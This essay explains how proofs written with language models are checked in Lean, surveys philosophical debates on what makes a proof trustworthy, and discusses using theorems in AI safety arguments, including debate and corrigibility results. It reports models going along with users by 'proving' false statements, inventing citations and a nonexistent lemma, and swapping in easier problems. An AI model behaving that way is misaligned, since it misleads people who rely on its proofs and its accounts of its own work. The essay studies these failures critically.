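# Checking mathematical proofs written with language models, and the standard that AI safety theory needs

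## Proofs, proof assistants and safety arguments

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true if certain assumptions are true. Mathematicians have traditionally written proofs for one another and checked them by reading. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs of research-level theorems. Software called a proof assistant can check a proof step by step if a person or a model first translates it into a language precise enough for a program.

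Both developments have moved quickly. In August 2026 the mathematician Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof assistant Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. In November, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), Lean users confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

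Some of the mathematics now written with these tools is about AI itself. Researchers prove theorems about ways to supervise, correct or switch off an AI system, and hope to cite them as reasons to believe that a real system is safe. Whether they should rely on a theorem in this way depends partly on how its proof was checked.

### Theorems, hypotheses, lemmas and counterexamples

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. Most theorems have the form "if A, then B". The A part is the hypothesis, the condition under which the conclusion holds, and there may be several. (The word also has an older sense, a conjecture that awaits proof, which survives in the name of the Riemann hypothesis.)

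A lemma is a smaller theorem that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. Heather Macbeth's textbook *The Mechanics of Proof* gives a simple example in its chapter *Parity and divisibility*. To show that n² + n + 4 is even for every integer n, Macbeth uses the lemma that every integer is either even or odd, then does the algebra separately for each case.

A counterexample is a case in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. One is enough to refute a general claim. Call two integers congruent modulo 4 if their difference is a multiple of 4. Congruent numbers can replace each other in addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not always in division. For example, 10 is congruent to 18, and 2 is congruent to 6, but 10/2 = 5 and 18/6 = 3 are not congruent, because they differ by 2. A long proof that used a lemma allowing this replacement in division would be broken,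 though its theorem might still be true and have another proof.

### One theorem, written and formal

A written proof uses ordinary mathematical prose and is meant for human readers. A formal proof uses a language so precise that a program can check every step. Macbeth's chapter gives both kinds of proof for many theorems, including the theorem that if n is an odd integer, then 3n + 2 is odd. An integer is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some integer k.

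The written proof takes two sentences. Let n be odd, so that n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Then 3n + 2 = 3(2k + 1) + 2 = 2(3k + 2) + 1, so 3n + 2 is odd.

Here is the same argument in Lean, slightly shorter than Macbeth's version:

```lean
theorem odd_example : ∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → Odd (3 * n + 2) := by
  intro n h
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 3 * k + 2
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line states that for every integer n, if n is odd, then 3n + 2 is odd. The proof starts after the word `by`. Its first line introduces an integer n and the assumption that n is odd, which is named h. The next line uses h to get an integer k with n = 2k + 1, and names this equation hk. The line with `use` gives 3k + 2 as the integer that will show 3n + 2 to be odd, which leaves the equation 3n + 2 = 2(3k + 2) + 1 to prove. The line with `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces n with 2k + 1, and `ring`, a routine for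 ordinary algebra, confirms that the two sides are equal.

The two versions follow the same steps, but mistakes are easier to catch in Lean. If an author writes 3k + 1 instead of 3k + 2, a tired reader of the prose may miss it, whereas in Lean the last step fails and the software reports an error. Similarly, if the author omits the assumption that n is odd, the Lean proof fails because it has nothing from which to obtain k. The assumption is necessary because when n = 2, 3n + 2 is 8, which is even.

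### What a proof assistant does

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes it as the most widely embraced proof assistant. Older ones include Isabelle, Mizar and Coq (now called Rocq). Lean users type a proof line by line while a side window shows the facts available so far and the remaining goal.

Commands such as `use` and `ring` are called tactics. Each is a small program that carries out a proof step or searches for one. Tactics build a single expression that contains the whole argument in Lean's logic, but they don't certify that the argument is correct. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof can therefore be checked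 mechanically by checking that the object has the right type.

Lean's kernel performs this check. It is small (about 8,000 lines of code in the standard version), and if it is correct, faults elsewhere in the system cannot let a false theorem through. Kernels have had bugs, and the kernel is not the only thing a user has to trust, but this design suits language models well because the search for a proof can be unreliable as long as the final check is sound. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, compare the arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate by any method and another runs a short check on it.

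Almost everyone who writes a formal proof builds on an existing library. Lean's community library, Mathlib, held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, according to Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, and a formal proof can cite any of them by name. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Lean* proves in two lines that there is a prime above any given number, by looking up Euclid's theorem in the library and adjusting the result slightly. The definitions matter as much as the theorems, because they determine exactly what a formal statement means. The library still has large gaps. Freer and Subramanian mention a theorem in probability whose formalization took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, with most of the effort going into background theory that Mathlib lacked.

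Lean checks whether a proof is correct but doesn't assess whether the theorem is worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, made this point to the Simons Foundation with the example of 17 + 18 = 35, which Lean will certify like any other theorem.

### Translating a statement and translating a proof

Formalization means translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof assistant can check. By hand, this can take months or years. When an AI system does the translation, it is called autoformalization. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that the start-up Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only a research paper on the densest way to pack spheres in 24-dimensional space, and Gauss turned it into around 120,000 lines of Lean.

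The word covers two tasks, and much of the confusion about machine-checked mathematics comes from conflating them. One is translating the statement, which in the example above means writing the first line. This doesn't require a proof, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should go. ZIB (2024), an introductory post on Lean, begins by stating that the sum of two even numbers is even, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The difficulty is making the formal statement faithful, which means giving it the same mathematical content as the written one. The kernel can't check this, because it compares the proof only with the formal statement, not with what the mathematician meant. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, lists faithfulness as one of the field's subtle open challenges.

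The other task, supplying a formal proof once the formal statement is fixed, is mainly search. Proofs are hard to find but take little compute to check, so a model can try thousands of candidates and keep one that passes.

Calling this second task "translation" can mislead, because a model can find a formal proof of the right statement without following the written proof. ZIB's post gives an example. It proves the even-numbers theorem in six lines that follow the ordinary argument, then runs one of Lean's search commands, which returns a one-line proof citing a library result. The one-line proof establishes the theorem, but it is no evidence about whether the six-line argument is correct, since an error in that argument would not affect it. A formal proof is faithful to a written one only if it has the same mathematical content, step for step or nearly so.

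### What a language model can do in a proof

"An AI proved it" can describe very different divisions of labor. A model can take part in at least five ways:

- It can suggest a lemma, or find an old one that fits. In *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), an AI system located classical lemmas that allowed a new reformulation of the problem.
- It can fill in steps of an argument whose outline is already there. In Lean this often runs as a loop, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes: the model sees the current goal and proposes a tactic, the proof assistant runs it, and the model gets the result or the error message back.
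- It can write the whole proof, in prose or in Lean.
- It can translate a statement or a proof into Lean.
- It can review a proof that a person or another model has written. A model in this role is a model reviewer.

Real projects mix these. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) covers a result from plasma physics. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the initial proof, Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and a mathematician acted as verifier. The Adam Mickiewicz lectures describe a project that used more systems, the formalization of a paper that builds all the elementary functions from a single operation. One system found Lean proofs for 84 of 88 pieces, another recommended the architecture, a third organized the work, and a fourth turned the Lean back into prose so that people could compare it with the original. A human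 chose what to prove and approved the result.

The model's role determines where an undetected mistake can end up. A bad suggestion for a lemma mostly wastes time, since somebody still has to prove the lemma. A proof in prose is riskier. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of model-written arguments that look convincing but contain subtle gaps, incorrect references or invalid steps. A mistranslated statement is worse in one respect, because the proof assistant's kernel can certify a proof of the wrong statement. People also often formalize only part of a result. The paper on k-differentials formalizes the combinatorial core in Lean and leaves the number-theoretic reduction in prose, because the reduction rests on two well-known lemmas that would have taken extra work to formalize. That was a reasonable choice, and the paper is open about it, but Lean checked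 only one lemma, not the whole argument.

### Safety arguments and the theorems in them

A safety argument is a structured case, from evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers usually call it a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They think much of the AI work uses the name without following enough of the method. In older industries, engineers develop the argument alongside the system, from its first design to its retirement, whereas AI developers have mostly tried to justify a finished model at release.

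*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. A claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence might be that the model failed a set of tests, and the argument would have to show why failing them means it lacks the ability. Formal methods, which include machine-checked proofs, are one of the seven kinds of evidence the paper lists. So a theorem is normally one premise among many, and most of the others are not mathematical.

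Safety-relevant mathematics consists of theorems meant to serve as premises in a safety argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove that in a certain kind of debate between two AI systems, an honest debater who assigns probabilities to an opponent's claims can win on average against a dishonest opponent while using a comparable amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how such a result could be used, since its argument that a model will answer honestly rests mainly on training the model through this kind of debate game. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown, and proves that an agent that ranks five goals in a particular order will always wait for a human's decision in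 a one-round game with an off switch.

Theorems about ciphers can play the same role, for example if a developer relies on encryption to keep a model from thieves. They also show why it matters which theorem is proved. The one-time pad is a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a secret bit of key. Freer and Subramanian prove in Lean that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the original message, using a single line that checks the four possible cases. The proof is correct, but the theorem doesn't show that the cipher keeps messages secret, because a "cipher" that left every message unchanged would also satisfy it. A safety argument would need a theorem about what an eavesdropper without the key can learn.

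What should be checked before anyone relies on such a theorem, by whom, and how strictly? Opinions already differ about Lean alone. Xena's post describes two camps. One holds that a paper with Lean code is simply correct. The other concludes that the code shows little, citing a past soundness bug (a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false) and models' tendency to game their tests. The post sides with neither. The disagreement matters more in safety theory. A false theorem in pure mathematics usually leads to a retraction and some wasted work, while a developer who relies on one to release a system may learn of the error only when the system fails. That is a reason for a stricter standard. However, checking takes time and skill, and a safety argument has other premises, many of them much less certain than its mathematics.

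## What it takes to know that a proof is correct

A report that somebody has "verified" a theorem can mean any of four things:

- The theorem is true.
- The written proof is valid, so that every step follows from the hypotheses, earlier steps or established results.
- A formal proof exists, and a proof assistant has accepted it.
- Somebody understands why the theorem holds, well enough to explain the main ideas to another expert.

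A valid written proof guarantees that the theorem is true. So does a formal proof, as long as the checker is sound and the formal statement is faithful to the theorem. Apart from these two guarantees, one of the four often holds without the others.

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions have different colors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). Kempe's proof was flawed, but it contained key ideas that survived in the proof Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found in 1976, using a computer to work through a huge number of cases. They later wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed" by it. More than twenty years after that proof, Thomas still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update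 on the Four-Color Theorem*.

Mathematicians can also understand a proof without having written it all down. By 1980 the geometer William Thurston had proved a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces and was explaining it to audiences from several fields, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts that he never published the proof in full. Peter Scholze worked out a valid proof in 2019, almost entirely in his head, but it had so many interacting parts that he thought he might have missed something. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* describes how about a dozen Lean users formalized the part he doubted most and confirmed in May 2021 that it was correct.

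*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a formal proof of the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

### Proof as a social process

Mathematicians trusted proofs long before software could check any. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) tried to explain why in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which attacked program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that a program does what it should. Advocates of verification wanted to give software the certainty of mathematics. De Millo and colleagues answered that mathematics doesn't get its certainty from formal logic.

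"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes a proof as a message. Its author tries it out on colleagues at a blackboard or over the phone, circulates a draft, and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. A theorem that survives this process is very probably true. According to the paper, a formal verification can't go through the same process because nobody will read thousands of lines of shallow substitutions, so people must either believe it blindly or not believe it at all.

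Their own evidence is less favorable to human readers than they suggest. They describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results and then exchanged proofs. Each group had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the other's proof, but neither could find one. Opinion shifted because a third group produced an independent proof that agreed with the American result.

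The paper's predictions have also held up poorly. De Millo and colleagues thought that a verifier run on a real program would never print "VERIFIED", but proof assistants now accept proofs far longer than anyone could read. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*, later credited the paper with "some excellent observations". He complained that it contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering, with no verification at all, with a kind of verification that only naive enthusiasts defended. One of the paper's objections still holds, however. Somebody has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no formal proof can certify that step.

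### Proofs that nobody can survey

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it holds. Nobody can do this for the part of Appel and Haken's four-color proof that a computer carried out. Belief in the theorem therefore rests partly on experience with computers, which is empirical evidence of the kind that physicists use.

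Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius named Simon among them. Simon publishes ordinary proofs for a while, then starts to announce results and say that he has checked the proofs but they are too long to print. The Martians are so impressed that they come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form and is more respectable only because people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

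Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori (knowable without observation), however people arrive at them. But this mainly concerns the theorem, and Tymoczko was worried about the evidence for it. A better reply is that some human proofs fail his test too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a basic theorem of algebra, takes up around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and no one person has followed all of it. Anyone who cites the theorem relies on other people's reading, and people are worse than computers at checking long lists of cases.

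### Probabilistic proofs and trust in the author

If mathematicians accept proofs that no one has read in full, it is hard to see why they refuse proofs that rely on chance. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, makes this argument by comparing two ways of showing that a large number n is prime. Trial division gives a deductive proof by dividing n by every number up to √n. Michael Rabin's test instead picks numbers below n at random and checks whether each is a witness, meaning a number with a property that can occur only if n is composite (not prime).

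If n is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. The chance that k random picks all miss a witness is therefore at most (1/4)^k, which for 20 picks is less than one in a trillion. A random 100-digit number is about 230 times as likely to be composite as prime, but if 20 picks find no witness, the chance that it is composite is still below one in a billion. Trial division on a number of that size could need up to 10^50 divisions, and an error in any of them could make the result wrong.

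So the method that mathematicians refuse to count as proof can be the more reliable one. Fallis finds no goal that satisfactorily justifies the refusal. Certainty doesn't justify it, because deductive proofs contain mistakes too. Understanding doesn't either, because mathematicians value it but don't require it. They accept trial division as proof, even though it doesn't explain why a number is prime. He concludes that there may be no good reason, as far as knowledge is concerned, for accepting only deductive proofs.

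*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022) replies that anyone who accepts that such proofs give knowledge must also accept that people can know, from the odds alone, that their lottery ticket will lose. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the odds printed on a ticket are the same whether or not it wins, while the result of Rabin's test depends heavily on whether n is prime.

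Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, also makes that point and answers Fallis differently. He calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion by considering the steps, without needing to know how the author found them. Rabin's test fails this condition. Suppose an author publishes 100 numbers below n, none of which is a witness that n is composite. If the author picked them at random, n is almost certainly prime. But up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n can be non-witnesses, so a dishonest author could have searched for 100 of them. The reader can't tell from the list how the numbers were chosen, and has to trust the author that they were random.

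A transferable proof can have gaps, as long as experts can still follow the argument. Transferability is a virtue of communities more than of individuals. When every argument is open to inspection, later mathematicians with higher standards can go back and find old mistakes, which they couldn't do if part of the evidence were somebody's word. Easwaran describes what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they are right to insist on transferability. The natural sciences do without it, since readers of an experimental report must trust that the author ran the experiment.

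Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, denies that the condition separates the two kinds of proof, because a skeptical reader of Rabin's test can pick new random numbers and run it again. Easwaran answers that the reader then has a different proof from the author's. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, takes up a harder problem. Mathematicians accept some proofs with real mistakes in them, because other experts could repair the mistakes without much new mathematics. An expert who examined every step of such a proof ought to stop at the mistake, unconvinced. In practice, acceptance seems to depend partly on a judgment that the main ideas are sound.

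### Understanding as a check

Thurston argues in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. People wanted to understand the theorem, and the computer proof showed only that it was true.

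He also wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at noticing where an argument might be weak, so mathematics owes its reliability to "mathematicians thinking carefully and critically about mathematical ideas". His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly believed because of its high-level ideas. The proof turned out to have a serious gap, but the experts were right about the theorem and the approach, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the gap in 1994.

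Thurston was defending his own work as well as mathematics, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his theorem on three-dimensional spaces as a warning about great insights that come without complete proofs. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they objected that his essay steered away from the importance of a reliable written record. Thurston's own account partly supports them. Around 1,200 people received his notes on the subject, and a typical response was that the notes were beautiful but a seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

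### When the author is a model

Easwaran's distinction applies to language models without much change, although none of these philosophers was writing about them. If an expert can check that each step of a model's proof follows, the proof isn't testimony, and the model's reliability matters no more than a stranger's would. If the proof contains the words "a routine calculation shows" and the expert can't readily do the calculation, the expert is relying on the model's testimony.

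A model's claim that a step is easy is harder to evaluate than a mathematician's. Colleagues can weigh a mathematician's remark against that person's record, and the mathematician's reputation suffers if the remark is false. A model can write the same remark without having done any calculation, and a new version often replaces the model before anyone has learned where it tends to go wrong. Even a good record on one task may not carry over to another. Easwaran quotes a friend's description of the logician Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his conjectures kept failing but kept leading to good theorems. A model might likewise be excellent at finding true theorems but unreliable at proving them.

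Someone who agrees with Fallis might reply that a good enough success rate is all anyone needs. If a model reviewer accepts one invalid proof in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves an invalid proof three times is one in a thousand. Errors in Rabin's test are independent because the picks are random, and the figure of three quarters is a theorem. Three runs of the same model may well miss the same mistake, and no theorem limits how often this happens.

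To accept a formal proof, the reader needs to trust the checking software and the formal statement, but not the model that wrote the proof, and can run the check again on another machine. Easwaran regards computer proofs as a borderline case of transferability, since the reader can inspect any segment but doesn't go through the whole argument. Tymoczko would add that the evidence is still empirical. But it is much better evidence than "Simon says", because many people can test a checker on many proofs.

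For De Millo and colleagues, and for Thurston, a formal proof would be only a start. Terence Tao's ranking of three results from November 2026 shows what they would find missing. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them in decreasing order of how "digested" they are:

- The most digested concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. It shows that a solution can blow up, or stop being smooth, after a finite time. Three mathematicians, with heavy AI assistance, wrote a human-readable proof and formalized it in Lean.
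- Next is the same kind of result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. It also has a Lean proof. The paper is "technically human-readable" and its strategy is clear: build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. However, it still needs work to become a proper written proof.
- Last is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with an enormous proof that exists only in Lean.

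The three theorems are ranked by the state of their written proofs and how well people understand those proofs. The ranking doesn't reflect how certain the theorems are, because all three have formal proofs. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* that such a ranking would have made little sense until recently, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated formal proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

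Mathematicians still digest proofs much as De Millo and colleagues described. When an earlier AI-assisted result on fluids came out in September, one of its authors explained the key ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone. For the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people are working backward from the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and traces most of the difficulty to a single estimate. But this process needs willing readers, and models can increase the number of theorems much faster than anyone can increase the number of readers. Readers were already scarce in 1979, when De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year and noted that most were ignored.

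### What a safety argument needs

A safety argument uses a theorem as a premise, so the most important thing is that the theorem is true. A formal proof is very strong evidence of that if the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, and a developer who has such a proof can often do without a written one. If the theorem is true and the real system meets its hypotheses exactly, the conclusion holds even if nobody can explain why.

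Sometimes, though, a developer builds something from the proof and not just from the theorem. Suppose a theorem states that some training method makes honesty the winning strategy in a debate between two AI systems, and the written proof describes such a method. If the proof contains an error, the method it describes may not work, even if the theorem is true because another method does. The developer could then train the model with a method that fails. The written proof therefore has to be valid, and a formal proof that reaches the theorem by a different route would not reveal the error.

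A theorem's truth is also not enough when a real system meets the hypotheses only roughly, as real systems usually do. The one-time pad keeps a message perfectly secret if each bit of the key is a fair coin flip and nobody uses the key twice. If the key generator produces 0 with probability 0.51, each encrypted bit matches the message bit 51% of the time, because combining a bit with 0 leaves it unchanged. This is a small leak. If the sender instead uses one key for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted texts, which cancels the key, and can often work out both messages from the result.

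The secrecy theorem covers neither case. Someone who understands its proof can see that the first fault is minor and the second disastrous, but knowing only that the theorem is true isn't enough to tell. Lean helps somewhat, because if a user deletes a hypothesis, the proof breaks at the steps that used it. This shows where the hypothesis matters, but not how much damage a small violation of it does.

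De Millo and colleagues saw a related danger in program verification. A programmer who gets the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program is formally correct, but not "within what limits it will work", and may be tempted to remove safeguards that now look unnecessary. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language made for verification. Its designers left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

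## How proofs written with language models go wrong

A developer who builds a training method from a proof needs the proof itself to be valid. Proofs written with language models fail in a handful of recurring ways. Some failures are slips that an expert would easily correct, while others invalidate the whole argument. People make most of these mistakes too, but in a model's proof they tend to occur in different places, and fluent prose makes several of them harder to notice.

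### A reversed condition

At the start of August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a document containing ten results that an unreleased model had found. Chapter 6 is about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players, who cannot communicate and who win or lose together. The players may share an entangled quantum state, which can help them coordinate their answers. The chapter proves that if their best chance of winning one game is below 1, their chance of winning n separate copies all at once shrinks exponentially as n grows.

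The proof is by contradiction. It supposes that the players win all n copies with some probability ϑ that is too high for the theorem to be true. A lemma then finds a small set D of copies with a useful property: given that the players have won every copy in D, they win the remaining copies with probability at least 1 − δ on average. The procedure for finding D is simple:

1. Start with D empty.
2. Work out the average chance of losing a remaining copy, given that the players have won every copy in D.
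3. If that average is more than δ, add to D a copy whose own chance of a loss is more than δ, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each addition multiplies the chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. But this chance never falls below ϑ, because players who win all n copies also win those in D. The procedure therefore stops early, and when it stops, the average chance of a loss is at most δ, as the lemma requires.

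Later in August, two researchers reported in a note that a condition in this lemma was reversed. Suppose steps 2 and 3 used the chance of winning instead of the chance of losing, and the players were certain to win every copy. The correct procedure would stop at once with D empty, but the reversed one would keep adding copies until none remained, because each has a winning chance of 1. The chance of winning everything in D would also never shrink, so the argument that the procedure stops early would fail.

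Changing one condition back repairs the proof. The proof's own wording supports this change, since the instruction is to choose a copy whose "individual conditional failure is larger than δ", and the later lines follow from that version. The error doesn't affect the theorem, and *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), posted on 12 August, proves a stronger bound. A specialist who reads for the idea may well see "lose" whichever word is there, but a programmer who implemented the procedure as written would get the wrong set.

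It is also unclear whether such an error would be the model's or a person's. OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, states that the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. An error in the written version could have come from either of the first two steps, and the Lean version might not contain it.

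### A false account of something standard

In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who is formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, needed the theory of finite flat group schemes, a topic in algebraic geometry. As he describes in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he gave some classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT, had the two models write an exposition together, and read it through. The day before a workshop, he passed it to Logos, a group with its own AI tool. On the first day of the workshop, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and they had an explicit counterexample.

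The exposition had misdescribed a standard construction, and the tool proved the claim wrong. At first this looked like another refutation of a well-known conjecture, since AI systems had been producing those for weeks. Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the exposition, and he fixed the text. He was struck that the tool had given a proof, which is much more useful than a complaint that a step is hard to follow.

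Experts may be bad at catching this kind of error because they tend to skim descriptions of constructions they know well and supply the correct version from memory. Mathematicians read the standard parts of a paper quickly for good reason, since a competent colleague usually gets them right.

Citations can go wrong in the same way. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI solutions sometimes cited papers that do not contain the claimed results, even though several of the systems tried to check their citations. A mathematician writing in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* found models "confidently citing non-existent, untrue results" in solutions to one of the mathematician's own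 problems. A corrected reference repairs the proof if the cited result is true and someone else has proved it, but if the result is false, the proof has a gap at the step that relies on it.

### A step that needs more than the author proved

An argument can also use a fact under conditions where nobody has shown that it holds. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists omitted conditions and implicit assumptions among the usual faults of model-written proofs, along with skipped derivations and early mistakes carried through to a plausible conclusion.

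A clear recent example is a theoretical computer science paper whose *Retraction Note* (2026) does not mention AI. The paper analyzed a random process step by step. One lemma bounded the probability of an event, and the main argument needed that bound to hold at every step, whatever had happened so far. An anonymous referee noticed that the bound held only on average over all possible histories. All the paper's results depended on the lemma.

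For example, suppose a bag holds two trick coins, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and someone draws one at random and tosses it ten times. The chance of heads on any given toss is 1/2. Anyone who assumes it stays 1/2 whatever the earlier tosses showed will multiply ten halves and get a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten heads. The real chance is 1/2, because after one head every later toss must also be a head.

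This kind of error is easy to miss because each sentence is true by itself. The bound is correct, and so is the general theorem that the argument applies to it, but the bound doesn't establish all of the theorem's hypotheses. To find the error, a reader has to write out those hypotheses and check each one. Sometimes the missing condition does hold and the author only has to prove it, but sometimes, as with the coins, the conclusion is false.

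### An easier problem in place of the one asked

In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) describes a "particularly insidious bug" in which a model rewrites the problem as something easier to prove but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, and sometimes they aren't. Jones prefers models that display their chain of thought, the working they produce before an answer, because it shows how the model interpreted the question and which simplifications it made.

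A problem from a 2025 competition shows how natural it can look to substitute a much easier problem for the original. Given a positive integer c, the task is to find all functions f, from the integers that are at least 10^100 to the integers, that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The zero function works, and the hard part is showing that no other function does. A solver might try constant functions, find that f(x) = k requires k = 2k and hence k = 0, and conclude that the zero function is the only solution. Every line of that calculation is correct, but it only rules out other constant functions.

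A proof written with a language model may be correct but prove a different statement from the one asked for, so a reader who checks only the steps will accept it. To catch the error, the reader has to compare the last line with the original question. To repair it, somebody has to prove the missing step from the proved statement to the original one, and that step often contains all the difficulty. A translation into Lean can also substitute a different statement in this way.

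### Going along with the user

Models also tend to accept what a user tells them, which is called sycophancy. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured this tendency in mathematics in *BrokenMath*. They collected problems from 2025 competitions and had a model turn each into a false but plausible statement, which a medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined or threw out. For example, they turned the problem about functions into a request to show that a function other than zero exists. They then asked eleven models to prove the resulting 501 false statements.

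The best model, GPT-5, produced a "proof" of the false statement 28.5% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so 70.1% of the time. The rates were higher on proof problems than on problems with a numerical answer. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false statement in 20.8% of cases when it could solve the original problem and in 47.2% when it couldn't. These models are all from 2025, so the figures do not describe current ones.

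A model might offer a proof of a false statement because it can't tell that the statement is false. Petrov and colleagues argue that the user's framing matters too. In their test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, offered proofs of more than half of the false statements when asked to prove them, but successfully disproved the vast majority when asked to do that instead. This is good evidence that the wording of the request changes the answer, but weaker evidence that the model could have detected the falsehoods unaided, because asking for a disproof implies that the statement is false.

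The same habit can lead a model to reject a correct proof. The set theorist Asaf Karagila describes an example in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*. He asked the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 where the mistake was in the "incorrect proof" of a theorem from a paper he had written with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut, which a journal had accepted. ChatGPT first attributed to the proof a step that it didn't contain. When Karagila pointed this out, ChatGPT agreed, then alleged a different mistake, in the use of a known theorem, and defended that claim by denying basic facts about large cardinals. On another day Karagila asked for an analysis of the proof without suggesting that anything was wrong, and ChatGPT replied that it seemed to hold up. A version of Google's Gemini placed an error in Lemma 3.2. When Karagila objected that the paper has no such lemma, Gemini replied that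 a revision had removed it.

Karagila could tell that the objections were empty because he had written the proof. A student given the same answers might have abandoned a correct argument.

Models can also be wrong about a true claim for reasons that have little to do with the user. In July 2026 a mathematician working with Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for more than 80 years. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials and their Jacobian determinant, which describes how a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. Algebra is enough to check that the counterexample has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

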